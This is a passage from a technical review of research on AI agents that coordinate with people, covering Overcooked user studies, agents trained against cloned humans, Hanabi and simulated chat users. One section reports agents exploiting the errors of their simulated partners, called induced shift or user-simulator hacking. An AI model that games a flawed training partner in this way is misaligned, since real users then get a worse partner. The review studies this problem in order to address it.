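Loftin and Oliehoek proposed assuming instead that the partner adapts rationally. In one version, the partner uses a complicated policy only if it expects to earn more from it than from a simpler one. A partner that is sure the AI will always play X has no reason to use a grim trigger, because it would earn no more than always playing X. If the partner thinks X and Y are equally likely, it expects to earn more by adapting to the AI. Another version limits how many levels deep the partner can reason about the AI. Loftin and Oliehoek did not prove that either assumption makes learning possible.

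A year later, Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek offered a more precise model, which they call social intelligence. Each member of a socially intelligent group is consistent, meaning that it has low regret with any partner. Any two members are also compatible, meaning that together they do about as well as in some efficient equilibrium. (In an equilibrium, neither player gains by switching alone, and it is efficient if no other equilibrium is better for both players.) The researchers showed how to build such agents. Each agent follows an agreed convention while its regret stays low, and switches to an ordinary learning algorithm if its regret rises too far.

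An outsider still can't work out from rationality of this kind which convention to follow. Loftin and colleagues pointed out that a group could begin every interaction with a secret sequence of moves and stop cooperating with anyone who gets it wrong. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) then proved that the two assumptions alone can't ensure cooperation with a new partner whose preferences are private.

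They found that recordings of the group's members playing with one another can supply the missing information. Their AI imitates a member for the first few rounds to get through the opening and learn what the partner wants. It then commits to a fixed mixture of actions, chosen so that the partner does well by playing their best reply. A consistent partner will find a good reply to it. This reverses the arrangement with a frozen clone, because now the AI's strategy is fixed and the person adapts.

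The advantage is that the AI needs a human model only for the opening. The number of recordings required grows with N²⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾, where N is the number of actions and t is the number of rounds to imitate. With two actions, this factor is 256 for three rounds and about 4.4 trillion for twenty. The recordings must also include the players' preferences, which real data rarely do.

Consistency is also a questionable standard for human partners, because Loftin and colleagues define it with external regret. In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) use the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can cooperate or defect, to illustrate the problem. In their version, each player earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a player who defects alone earns 1. Two players who start by cooperating and then copy each other's last move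 cooperate forever. Yet each has an external regret of 0.4 per round, because defecting against a cooperator would have earned 1. Players with no external regret in the long run end up defecting and earn 0.2. People who cooperate because they expect others to do the same in return would therefore not count as consistent.

### Limits on how a partner changes

Other guarantees limit how partners can change, whatever their reasons for changing. Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory, because such an opponent may punish the first move forever. If the opponent's reaction depends only on the learner's last m actions, the learner can repeat each action for a block of more than m rounds and use an ordinary algorithm that treats each block's average as the result of one round. When the learner has a fixed list of actions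 and sees only the results of those it takes, total policy regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3), so reducing the average regret per round to a tenth takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

A partner's short memory does not guarantee that an AI can learn to cooperate with it if the partner also remembers its own moves. In a counterexample by Liu and colleagues, the partner's second move depends on the AI's first, and the partner then repeats its own previous move forever. The AI's first move therefore determines all the partner's later moves, even though the partner never looks back more than one round. For their positive results, Liu and colleagues assume that the influence of earlier events fades as play goes on.

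The number of policies is a further obstacle in tasks with many states. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, showed that even if the opponent has a short memory and reacts in a fixed way, the learner may have to try nearly every policy, because the reaction to one can reveal nothing about the reaction to another. With ten states, two actions and five steps per episode, there are 2⁵⁰ simple policies, about a quadrillion. Learning becomes feasible if the opponent's behavior in each situation depends only on what the learner does there. A person drying dishes might meet this condition if the learner's new way of washing glasses didn't affect how she handled the pans, but not if a chipped glass led her to inspect everything.

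Another kind of guarantee is possible if the partner changes slowly. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) considers people such as drivers getting used to a car's autopilot. It assumes a shared reward and an AI that knows the task and sees the partner's policy after each episode. Over T episodes, the partner's action probabilities may change by at most about T^(−α) from one episode to the next, where α is positive. The paper's algorithm gives more weight to recent episodes and changes its own policy gradually, since people may react badly to sudden changes. Its total regret grows no faster than T^(1 − 3α/7), or T^(1/4) if that is larger. For example, if α is ½ and there are 10,000 episodes, the partner's probabilities may change by about 0.01 per episode, and the bound on average regret is about 0.14, ignoring constant factors. If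 the permitted change doesn't shrink as T grows, a fast algorithm with a similar guarantee is unlikely to exist, because it would also solve a problem that computer scientists believe is intractable.

This is external regret, so it leaves out how the partner would have responded to another policy. Radanovic and colleagues connect it to the team's reward by also requiring that the AI's half of the best joint policy remain useful when the partner does something else. The three-letter game violates this condition, because playing A against B earns −20. Two players can be stuck on C in that game and still satisfy the speed limit, since neither changes.

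A practical agent can also track changes in its partner's behavior without predicting how its own actions will cause them. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) keeps a set of partner types learned in training and estimates which one fits the current partner. It allows for the partner switching types several times within an episode.

Liu and colleagues assume that the partner changes slowly, and they use a measure of regret that includes the partner's reactions. A partner who copies the AI's last move doesn't count as changing, because the rule stays the same even when the moves vary. They limit the total change in the partner's rule over time, so a few abrupt changes are acceptable. Halving the average regret with the same total change takes their algorithm roughly sixteen times as many rounds. The guarantee also requires both players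 to keep a minimum probability on every action, whatever has happened before, so it doesn't cover a user who leaves for good.

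## The Overcooked study: a cloned human and real people

Finding out how people respond to an AI takes experiments. Carroll and colleagues built their simplified Overcooked in 2019 for what is now the best-known experiment on clones as training partners. They asked whether an agent that practices with a crude model of people makes a better teammate than one that practices only with other agents. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), Zhang, Liang and colleagues count more than 700 papers that have since used Overcooked to study coordination with unfamiliar partners. Later studies, such as *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), also follow Carroll and colleagues in testing new agents with a separate clone that stands in for a person.

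### Five kitchens and two clones

Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot and wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook. They then put the soup in a dish and carry it to a serving area, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them, such as picking up an onion.

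The rules are simple, but the cooks constantly have to guess each other's next move. In one situation, the person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the AI faces a pot that still needs an onion. Because of the walls, the team would do best if the person turned around to fetch the onion and the AI delivered the soup. An AI that expects this goes to get a dish, but if the person is also getting one, nobody fills the pot.

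The study used five layouts, each with its own difficulty.

| Layout | Main difficulty | Recorded games | Typical score of two clones together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily collide | 16 | Similar to average people |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for a different job | 17 | Similar to average people |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks must get past each other on a ring | 16 | Similar to average people |
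| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone | 12 | Clearly lower |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter beats carrying them around it | 15 | Clearly lower |

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, playing games of about 1,200 steps. They discarded games in which a pair scored less than roughly what one person could score alone (220 points, or 11 soups, in Cramped Room). For each layout, they randomly split the remaining games into two groups and trained a clone on each. One clone was the training partner, and the other, called the proxy, took the person's place in the tests so that the agents met a partner they had not practiced with.

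Each clone was trained on only about 18,000 recorded decisions, so the researchers represented each situation with 64 hand-picked features, such as the positions of the nearest onion and the other cook. The features covered only the present, so a clone could not respond to something its partner had done earlier, such as blocking its path ten steps before. Clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so a hand-written rule made them act at random after three steps in the same position. The researchers trained five versions of each clone and picked a pair in which the proxy scored slightly higher than the training clone, because they expected real people to play better than the clones.

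### The agents

One agent trained by self-play. Another came from population-based training, in which three networks practiced with one another in every pairing, and the training program periodically replaced the weakest with a copy of the strongest that had slightly different training settings. One might expect an agent from this group to cope better with strangers because it has practiced with more than one partner.

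An agent that trained with a competent clone from the start tended to let the clone do all the cooking and never learned to play. The researchers therefore began with self-play, pairing the agent with a copy of itself, and gradually replaced the copy with the clone. They skipped this step in Forced Coordination, where an idle cook earns nothing. For comparison, they also used the training clone itself as the AI player, with no reinforcement learning. This imitation agent behaves as a typical person would, whether or not that suits its partner.

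Two other agents planned ahead by search instead of learning from practice. The joint planner worked out the best plan for both cooks, took its own first step, looked at what its partner had done, and planned again. The other planner used a clone to predict its partner's moves and planned only its own. Both needed so much computation that the researchers could run them on only two layouts.

Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent directly with the proxy and gave a planner the proxy as its human model. These "gold standard" versions indicate how well an AI could do if its model of its partner were exactly right.

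### Results with the simulated person

In games of 400 steps, the self-play and population-trained agents did very well with partners like themselves and far worse with the proxy. They struggled to match even the imitation agent. The clone-trained agent outperformed both and came closer to the gold standard. The proxy's clumsiness caused part of the drop, since even the gold-standard agent scored less with it than two self-play agents scored together. But the gold-standard agent still did much better with the proxy than the self-play agent did, so the self-play agent's wrong expectations must also have lowered its score.

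The proxy's rule never changes, so none of these differences can come from a partner adapting to the AI. The gap between the clone-trained agent and the gold standard comes only from model error. Model error probably hurts performance more with real people, because the two clones came from the same kind of recordings and the same training procedure. Carroll and colleagues thought the training clone was closer to the proxy than to any real person.

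Model error hurt the planners far more. The joint planner did even better with a copy of itself than the self-play agent did with its own, but its score also collapsed with the proxy, largely because it expected its partner to move without wasting a step. A planner that knew the proxy's exact rule did well, but the one that expected the training clone often scored little or nothing with the proxy. The researchers had made every player deterministic to keep the search manageable, so each clone always took its single most likely action. If the planner waits for its partner to step away from the pot, as the training clone would, but the proxy's most likely action is to stay, nothing in the kitchen changes. The planner then computes the same plan again, and neither player moves until time runs out. The reinforcement-learning agents played with clones that acted partly at random, which tends to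 break such deadlocks.

### Results with sixty people

For the user study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59 and assigned each to one type of agent: self-play, population-trained or clone-trained. Everyone played all five layouts in the same order. Teams with the clone-trained agent scored higher than both other groups in three layouts. In the remaining two, they scored about as high as the better of those groups.

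Across all layouts, the type of agent had a statistically significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The clone-trained agent beat both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained one (p < .01), and in some cases its teams outscored pairs of people. The researchers did not test the imitation agent with people. They argued it would have done worse in those cases, since an imitator rarely exceeds the people it copies.

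The advantage was smaller than in simulation, and it is less certain for any single layout than for the five combined. A reviewer for the NeurIPS conference, which accepted the paper, pointed out that the error bars in the submitted version were clearly separated in only two layouts, and asked for larger user studies. Another reviewer objected that researchers in human-robot interaction had long used models of imperfect people for planning. Carroll and colleagues acknowledged that work and said their contribution was to test the idea in deep reinforcement learning, where self-play was the usual method.

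The result also depends somewhat on which games count. The researchers removed 41 games out of a possible 300, in similar numbers for the three agents. In some, the player did nothing or the game ended early, and in many others the player made no attempt to cooperate. When the researchers put the games back, the clone-trained agent still beat the population-trained one, but its lead over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = .06). The overall effect was then F(2,250) = 4.10, which gives a p of about .02, although the paper prints p < .01.

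The uncooperative players knew that their partner was an AI, and many of them watched it or got in its way, apparently to see what would make it fail. Excluding them makes sense when comparing teammates. But they were responding to the AI in a way that a model cloned from two people trying to cook together is unlikely to predict, and a robot in a real kitchen would meet people like them.

### Human data or just more variety

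Carroll and colleagues raised another explanation for their results. The clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent that practices with it encounters a wider range of situations. Perhaps the agent did better because of this variety, and not because the clone resembled a person.

They considered this unlikely for two reasons. First, the population-trained agent had the same trouble as the self-play agent, even though population-based training is also supposed to make agents robust. Second, the joint planner still did badly with the proxy, even though a planner can compute a plan for any situation, including unfamiliar ones.

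Neither reason is conclusive. The population consisted of three networks with the same design that learned to play well with one another, so it may not have provided much variety. A human model helped the planners only if it was exactly right, and the planner with a slightly wrong model failed because no one in the kitchen ever acted randomly. That fits the idea that the clone's randomness was useful in itself.

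Differences between the layouts offer some evidence that the clone's accuracy also mattered. The clone was a very poor model of people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, and Carroll and colleagues suspected that this was why the clone-trained agent did less well there. If only randomness mattered, a poor clone should have been about as useful as a good one. But the layouts differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence.

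The researchers proposed a more direct test, training a single agent to work in any kitchen, but did not run it. Such an agent could not rely on habits that suit one floor plan, and might have to learn the same general rules of cooperation that people use. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran a very similar test in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. They wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and their agent practiced in these with copies of itself, without human data and without seeing the five standard layouts.

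Eighty people then played with this agent and several others, half of them in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. The agent scored higher than two agents trained on the layout being played, one through self-play and the other with a varied population of self-play partners. Players also rated it the most adaptive and the least frustrating, and it bumped into them least often. Only E3T, which trains on a single layout, scored higher. Like this agent, E3T uses no human data. It makes the training partner's actions partly random and trains an extra network to predict them.

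These results make the rival explanation more plausible than it looked in 2019, since training in varied kitchens and training with a partly random partner can both produce good teammates for people. But Jha and colleagues did not include a clone-trained agent, so we can't tell from their study whether human data would have helped further.

Training in varied kitchens doesn't get rid of private conventions, either. Zhang and colleagues trained several agents the same way and found that they still had different habits. When they held an onion just below a pot in Counter Circuit, some tended to move left and others to go up to the pot. The researchers also used a simpler game in which both players must meet at one of two goals. There, an agent that had practiced only with itself in varied layouts scored about half as much with new partners in new layouts as one that had also practiced with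 a varied set of frozen partners. The second kind of agent also scored highest with 73 people in Overcooked, though all its training partners were simulated.

Data from people can still be useful. In the discussion below *human ai collaboration*, an online commentary by one of the 2019 study's authors, a reply argues that the more kinds of partner an agent has to be ready for, the less it can coordinate with any of them. If you and another person each have to say "heads" or "tails" and win only if you match, you can probably manage it, but you have no hope with an arbitrary partner. Practice with varied partners can teach an agent to notice which convention its partner is following. But when both have to choose at once, the agent also needs to know which convention people tend to favor, and it can't learn that from partners that weren't modeled on people.

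### How people adapted to the agents

Carroll and colleagues guessed that the clone-trained agent's advantage shrank with real people because people, unlike the proxy, can learn an agent's habits and work around them. This would mostly help the self-play and population-trained agents, because theirs are the habits people need to work around.

The researchers described several cases and labeled them as speculation. In Cramped Room, a self-play agent carrying a soup goes right and then down to the serving area, even if a person is standing in the top right corner and another route is free. People figure this out and keep out of the corner. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agent acts as if traffic will flow in one direction during each part of the task, and it keeps colliding with anyone coming the other way until they give way. In Asymmetric Advantages, it uses only the top pot, and can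 end up waiting for the person to serve from that pot while the person is filling the bottom one.

The clone-trained agent was more flexible. It used both pots, and when it carried onions around the ring it tended to go whichever way suited the person's route. But when it carried a plate, it kept to the shorter path even if someone was in the way. It may have learned this habit partly from the rule for stuck clones, since a clone that stays blocked for three steps starts moving at random and may well clear the path. Carroll and colleagues called the agent adaptive, but it adapts in a narrower sense than people do. It responds to where the person is now but has no memory, so its behavior doesn't depend on how often that person has already given way.

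It also couldn't take advantage of people's ability to learn. An agent that always goes clockwise around the ring might be an awkward partner at first but an excellent one a minute later, once the person has learned to do the same. A clone never learns this, so an agent that tried going clockwise in training would keep colliding with it and drop the habit. Carroll and colleagues recognized the problem and suggested giving the human model a memory or explicitly modeling how people learn, which later researchers did.

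The researchers' guess about the smaller advantage is plausible, but the study does not establish it. The clone-trained agent may have lost some of its advantage even if nobody adapted, because the training clone predicts real people less well than it predicts the proxy. The agents also differed slightly between the two experiments. After the user study, the researchers found better training settings and updated the simulation results, but did not repeat the study with people, so some of the difference between the simulated and real results may come from tuning.

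Separating these explanations requires knowing how people's play changed over time. Carroll and colleagues measured how well various models predicted people's actions in the games with AI partners. The two clones predicted them fairly well, while the self-play and population-trained agents, used as models of their human partners, often made wrong predictions with high confidence. But these figures are averages over all the games. If people were adapting to the self-play agent, the clones' predictions would probably have been worse at the end of a game than at the start. Carroll and colleagues could have used the same recordings to check this.

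Other features of the design would have made adaptation hard to see even with such an analysis. A game with an AI lasted 400 steps, a third as long as the recorded games between people. The researchers had trained a separate agent for each layout, so players who had just got used to one agent's behavior had to start again with another. Because everyone played the layouts in the same order, the effects of practice can't be separated from the differences between layouts. The comparison therefore covers only people's early games with an agent that never changes, and a fixed human model might look better or worse after someone had played with the same agent for ten hours.

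A more recent Overcooked study, *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), did follow people's behavior over a series of games with an AI, counting how many dishes each partner delivered. Over time, people took on a growing share of the deliveries instead of putting onions in the pot. The team's score stayed about the same, so this change would not have been visible from the scores alone.

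## How training against a clone leads to situations the clone has never seen

A clone can be accurate in every recorded situation and still be a poor training partner, because the agent's behavior affects which situations come up. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) point out in *Optimal Behavior Prior* that training makes this worse. Reinforcement learning favors whatever scores well with the clone, so the agent has an incentive to move away from the situations that two people create together and toward those where the clone's errors raise the score. This change, called induced shift, begins during training, before the agent has met any person.

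### How the search for reward finds the clone's errors

Suppose the dishwashing robot can work at a human pace, which is worth 10, and the clone forecasts that value correctly. The robot can also choose from ten unusual plans, such as stacking the plates in towers, each worth 8. The clone has no data on these, so its forecasts for them are too high as often as they are too low. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the highest of the ten forecasts will be about 11 on average. The robot will therefore usually choose an unusual plan and earn 8. With a hundred unusual plans, the highest forecast rises to about 13, but the robot still earns 8. The errors average out to zero over all the plans, but the robot picks the plan with the highest forecast, which tends to be one the clone has overestimated. Searching more plans makes this overestimate larger.

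In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe this problem as overfitting to the partner. An agent may find an odd action that happens to make the clone play slightly better, although people would not react that way. In their Hanabi example, an agent trained in the usual way averaged 23.19 points with the clone, while the clone averaged 19.72 with a copy of itself. They took this as a sign of overfitting, though a stronger player would also raise the team's score without exploiting the clone.

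Induced shift can also cause response shift. Hu and colleagues warn that strategies built on the clone's errors may confuse human partners, who may then play differently or quit.

### Starting the clone from competent play

An untrained neural network chooses its actions more or less at random. Behavior cloning corrects this in situations the human data covers, but in other situations the clone may still act partly at random. Yang and colleagues therefore start from a network that can already do the task, assuming that people act more like experts than like random players.

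They first train an agent by self-play in Overcooked kitchens drawn from about 10¹³ possible layouts. They copy its network into the human model and then apply behavior cloning as usual, so the model only has to learn from the human data how people fall short of expert play. In one variant, they freeze every layer of the network except the last. Finally, they train the AI as a best response to this model in randomly drawn kitchens.

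Yang and colleagues tested the method with a simulated human, which played one game with itself in each of 40 kitchens. They trained the clones on half of these games and tested them in five other kitchens. In those five, an ordinary clone paired with a copy of itself never delivered a soup, while clones with the prior came much closer to the simulated human's score. Yet the two kinds of clone predicted the simulated human's actions about equally well. People and the simulated human stand still in about 55% of time steps, and the ordinary clone was accurate mostly because it overestimated how often they stand still. A good prediction score is therefore weak evidence that a clone will be a useful training partner.

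Agents trained with the improved clones earned the most with the simulated human in almost all the test kitchens, though sometimes by slim margins. They stayed out of their partner's way, while self-play agents often forced it to change course. An agent trained with the ordinary clone did even worse than the self-play agents.

Yang and colleagues used a simulated human instead of real people in this experiment, partly to rule out confounding factors such as how much users adapt to the agent, so their results concern only errors in the human model. The prior can also fail in tasks with several conventions, because it fills gaps in the human data with whichever convention self-play happened to reach, and people may follow another one.

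### Keeping the agent close to human play

Designers can improve the clone's predictions in unfamiliar situations and also reduce the agent's incentive to reach them. Hu and colleagues do both, using about 240,000 two-player Hanabi games from an online platform.

Hu and colleagues begin with an ordinary clone and use search to turn it into a stronger human model. The search program estimates the value Q(a) of each move a and chooses moves with probabilities proportional to c(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where c(a) is the clone's probability for the move. A large λ keeps play close to the clone's, and a small one allows stronger but less human play. They generate 250,000 games with a range of λ values and train a new model on them. This model can imitate several levels of skill and averages between 21.8 and 22.7 points when it plays with itself.

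They then train a best response to the new model with a modified form of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Q(τ, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a after observing the history τ. After each step, ordinary Q-learning moves this estimate toward the reward just received plus the value of the best next action. The modified update is

Q(τₜ, aₜ) ← rₜ + γ × Q(τₜ₊₁, a′)

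where a′ is the action a that maximizes Q(τₜ₊₁, a) + λ log c(a | τₜ₊₁)

Here rₜ is the reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, and c is the original clone. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary Q-learning. The agent also uses the sum in the second line to choose its own moves. Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1 in this step. If people make one move half the time and another once in a thousand times, the agent must expect at least 0.62 more points from the rare move than from the common one to choose it. Small errors in the clone's favor no longer attract the agent, but a large expected gain still does.

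During actual games, the agent also searches ahead before each move. The search is meant to catch disastrous mistakes in situations the agent did not encounter in training. Otherwise, a high λ keeps the agent close to its trained policy.

In the first experiment with people, 56 players of mixed skill each played with a human expert, an ordinary best response to the clone, and the new agent. They averaged 14.5 points with the experts, 16.7 with the ordinary agent and 17.2 with the new one, but the difference between the two agents was not statistically significant. In the second experiment, expert players alternated between the agents for up to 20 games. With the new agent, they averaged 22.2 points and got perfect scores in 32% of games, compared with 21.2 points and 23% with the ordinary one. These differences are suggestive but not statistically significant (p = .097 and p = .058).

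Hu and colleagues couldn't collect enough games to test the parts of their method separately, so it isn't clear how much the modified update contributed. The averages also combine early and late games, so they don't show whether the experts adapted to either agent.

Besides reducing induced shift, staying close to human play gives people less reason to change their behavior, because the agent acts in ways they recognize. But the penalty for departing from human play also discourages conventions that are unusual at first but easy for people to learn.

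### Practicing with a pool of partners

An agent can only exploit a clone's errors if its partner always makes the same ones, so another remedy is to train it with many partners. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) does this without any recordings of people. Its method, fictitious co-play, starts by training 32 Overcooked agents separately by self-play, so they can develop different conventions. The researchers save each agent before training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end of training, which gives 96 partners of varying skill. They then freeze these partners and train a new agent as a best response to the pool, with a randomly chosen partner in each game. The new agent has a memory, so it can learn to recognize what kind of partner it has.

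In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents in a shuffled order. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a clone, and people preferred it to all three. When the researchers left the early, unskilled versions of its partners out of training, the agent's average with a clone of human players fell from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7.

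The clone-trained agent may have been at a disadvantage in this comparison. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and used half the data to train its partner, while Carroll and colleagues had 12 to 17 games per kitchen. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* later reached the opposite result, with the clone-trained agent well ahead of fictitious co-play. However, its fictitious co-play pool was smaller, with 24 partners from eight self-play agents. So whether variety or human data helps more seems to depend on how much of each the designers have.

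That study mainly tested a way of creating new partners from existing ones. One network, the encoder, compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers that summarize the player's behavior. Another, the decoder, uses these numbers and the game so far to predict the player's next action. Drawing 16 new numbers at random creates a partner that need not match anyone in the recordings and may, for example, blend two styles of play. The agent practices with a new partner in every game. To prepare it for human partners in particular, the researchers encode a small set of human games, draw new partners from around the average of their encodings, and adjust the model with the human data.

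Eighty people then played with nine agents trained in different ways, including the seven below. The study used Counter Circuit and a harder version with two ingredients, where mixing up recipes can ruin the soup. The "varied pool" consists of self-play agents whose training also rewarded the group for varied behavior.

| What the agent practiced with | Average score, Counter Circuit | Average score, harder version |
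| --- | --- | --- |
| Fictitious co-play pool | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Generative model of that pool | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| Clone of human players | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generative model of human players | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Varied pool | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generative model of varied pool | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Generative model of varied pool, aimed at people | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Generative models usually helped, but the one trained on human data alone seems to have done worse than a plain clone in the harder kitchen. That difference was not significant. The best agent used both simulated and human data. It beat the varied pool in both kitchens, but its lead over the clone-trained agent in the harder kitchen could easily be due to chance (p = .43).

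People's scores rose during the study, which the researchers interpreted as adaptation. But people met a different agent in each round, and about half of them said they were new to Overcooked, so much of the improvement may have come from learning the game. The design can't show how someone adapts to one particular agent.

### Failures that average scores hide

Average scores can also miss rare but serious failures. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) borrowed a technique from software engineering and wrote tests for unusual situations in which the right action is obvious. For example, the agent may find an abandoned soup on a counter, or stand in the way of a partner who insists on delivering a soup. Some tests require memory, such as those in which the agent should notice that its partner has stopped moving and take over the partner's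 work.

None of the trained agents scored above 65%. A hand-written planner scored 86% on tests with unusual kitchen states and 95% on tests with difficult partners, so the tests were not unreasonably hard. It even scored 75% on the tests meant to require memory, although it had almost no memory.

Training with 20 clones instead of one improved both test results and average reward. But training with a population of hand-written human models usually left the results the same or made them worse. The researchers suspected that these models differed so much that the agent could not learn to play with all of them. Starting practice games from situations in the human recordings improved test results, but average reward stayed the same or fell, so a designer who looked only at the average would have rejected a change that made the agent more reliable.

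These tests are relevant to response shift because people who experiment with an agent will create unusual situations on purpose. Knott and colleagues note that human behavior often changes once an agent is in use. But a partner who stands still throughout a test is behaving in a fixed way, even if an unusual one, so passing the test doesn't show that an agent can handle someone who stands still because the agent kept blocking her path.

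### More human-like variety

Researchers have recently tried to make simulated partners vary in the ways people do. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) gave its partners human physical limits. In its test game, two players land a spacecraft together, with the AI controlling the main engine and its partner the side thrusters. Each of 45 training partners learned to fly with its own reaction delay (typically 140 to 190 milliseconds), a short pause after every action, and a limited ability to notice small changes in speed and tilt. The researchers then froze the partners and trained the AI with them.

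In a pilot study, 20 people played the game alone. They pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times per second on average, compared with 1.62 for the limited partners and 6.12 for agents without such limits. The limited partners were also closer to people on most other measures, though they corrected tilts faster than people did and varied less in how long they fired the main engine.

The AI trained with these partners averaged 203 points with new partners of the same kind and 267 with other kinds, while a fictitious co-play agent dropped from 280 to 233. This difference is partly an artifact, because the limited partners are the hardest to play with. The two agents did about equally well with kinds of partners that neither had trained with. Simmons and colleagues have planned a study with 100 people. They note that people adapt to their partners over time, and intend their method for first encounters,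 before that happens.

*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) presents a clone that designers can steer with words. A model that handles both images and text describes what is distinctive about each recorded player's behavior. Another network learns to produce such descriptions from recent play, and the clone chooses actions that fit the current description. In Cramped Room, this clone scored 152 points when paired with a separate model of a human player, while an ordinary clone scored 116. Designers can also write the first description themselves, which the researchers tested in a robotic task. In principle, this could produce a partner that becomes cautious after a collision, but designers would first have to know that people react that way.

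### Simulated users of chat assistants

A chat assistant can also learn to exploit the errors of the simulated user it practices with. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this user-simulator hacking. The paper compares two agents whose simulated users differed only in how randomly they chose their words. The agent with the more predictable user earned higher rewards in training and improved faster. But when another language model played the user, this agent's performance rose at first and then fell as training went on, while the other agent's held up. One would expect this pattern if an agent learns mostly the task early in training and mostly the simulator's quirks later.

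More realistic simulators should help, but instructions alone may not produce them. *AutoSim* (2026) compares simulated users of a conversational search engine with real ones. The simulated users wrote polite requests averaging 37.5 words, while real users averaged 12.8. The researchers tried telling the model to be terse, revising the instructions repeatedly, and showing it real messages as examples. Even after these changes, a program trained to tell simulated sessions from real ones would pick out the simulated one from a pair at least 85% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

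Training the simulator on real conversations is more promising. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulated user that was trained on human conversations, then trained further to show 13 realistic patterns of behavior. The researchers froze it and used it to train agents in eight environments. These agents did better than agents trained with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the user. The advantage held with all nine other user models tested, but those were also simulated.

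Evidence from real users is mixed. The assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with a role-playing simulator lost its gains with real users, though it did no worse than the untrained version. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that tests with people confirmed the gains from UserRL, a 2025 framework for training assistants with simulated users. Training with a frozen simulator can therefore help real users, at least when they are new to the assistant.

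None of these figures measures how users adapt. Measuring that would require following the same people for weeks as they use the same assistant. Unlike a frozen simulated user, someone who learns that an assistant always asks three questions before answering may start putting all the details into her first message, which would make the questions unnecessary.

### Whether enough variety makes a model of adaptation unnecessary

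Designers arguably don't need to model adaptation at all. An agent with a memory that has practiced with enough different partners can learn to recognize a partner's policy from a few moves and respond to it. If a person later changes her policy, she resembles another partner the agent has practiced with, and the agent can respond to her new behavior without knowing why she changed. People notice this flexibility. In the generative-model study, one player began leaving onions on a counter to save time and was impressed that the agent then did the same.

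Training may not produce such a flexible agent. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, argue that a single agent trained with a large pool can settle on a compromise that works tolerably with every partner but barely responds to what each one does. They grouped the partners by how well those partners played with one another and trained a specialist for each group. During a game, their program infers the partner's intentions and chooses a specialist to match. As they enlarged the pool from 5 to 75 partners in Counter Circuit, both approaches improved, but the specialists gained more. All the partners in these tests were simulated.

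Better training might solve that problem, but an agent trained only with fixed partners still has no reason to learn to lead. In the game with three letters, suppose a third of the training partners always play A, a third always play B and a third always play C. The agent learns to match whatever its partner plays. With a person who starts with C, it plays C from then on, and both earn 4 points per round. But if she tends to copy the agent's last move, the agent could play A, earn nothing for one round, and then earn 10 in every later round. Over 20 rounds, this gives 190 points instead of 80. The agent won't try it, because in training, switching away from C when its partner played C always lost it 4 points and never changed what the partner did.

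Adding partners who copy the agent would solve this. Playing A once loses 4 points with a partner who always plays C and gains 110 with one who copies, so trying A pays off on average if more than about 3.5% of the partners who start with C are copiers. A varied pool of partners can therefore be enough in principle, as long as they differ in how they change as well as in how they play. Designers then have to decide which ways of changing to include, and that requires some model of how people adapt.

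Existing pools may contain a little of this variety by accident. The partners in Strouse and colleagues' pool remember the current game, so some may respond to what the agent does. But like the stand-ins for Hanabi players, they don't remember earlier games. In the human studies that support diverse training, people played with each agent for only a few minutes, so the results don't show how well agents trained this way handle slower changes.

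## What people do when they face a predictable algorithm: repeated games and road traffic

Economists and security researchers have had people play against the same program for dozens of rounds, or return to a game over several weeks, so that they have time to learn how their opponent behaves. Most of these experiments involve some conflict of interest, so a player who understands the program can exploit it.

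### A market game against five programs

Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, had 550 people on the internet, and smaller groups in a laboratory, play 40 rounds of a market game against a computer. The person and the program each run a firm, and in every round both choose how many units of the same product to make. The price is 109 minus the total number of units, and each unit costs 1 to make. As long as the price is above zero, a firm that makes q units while its rival makes r earns

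profit = (108 − q − r) × q

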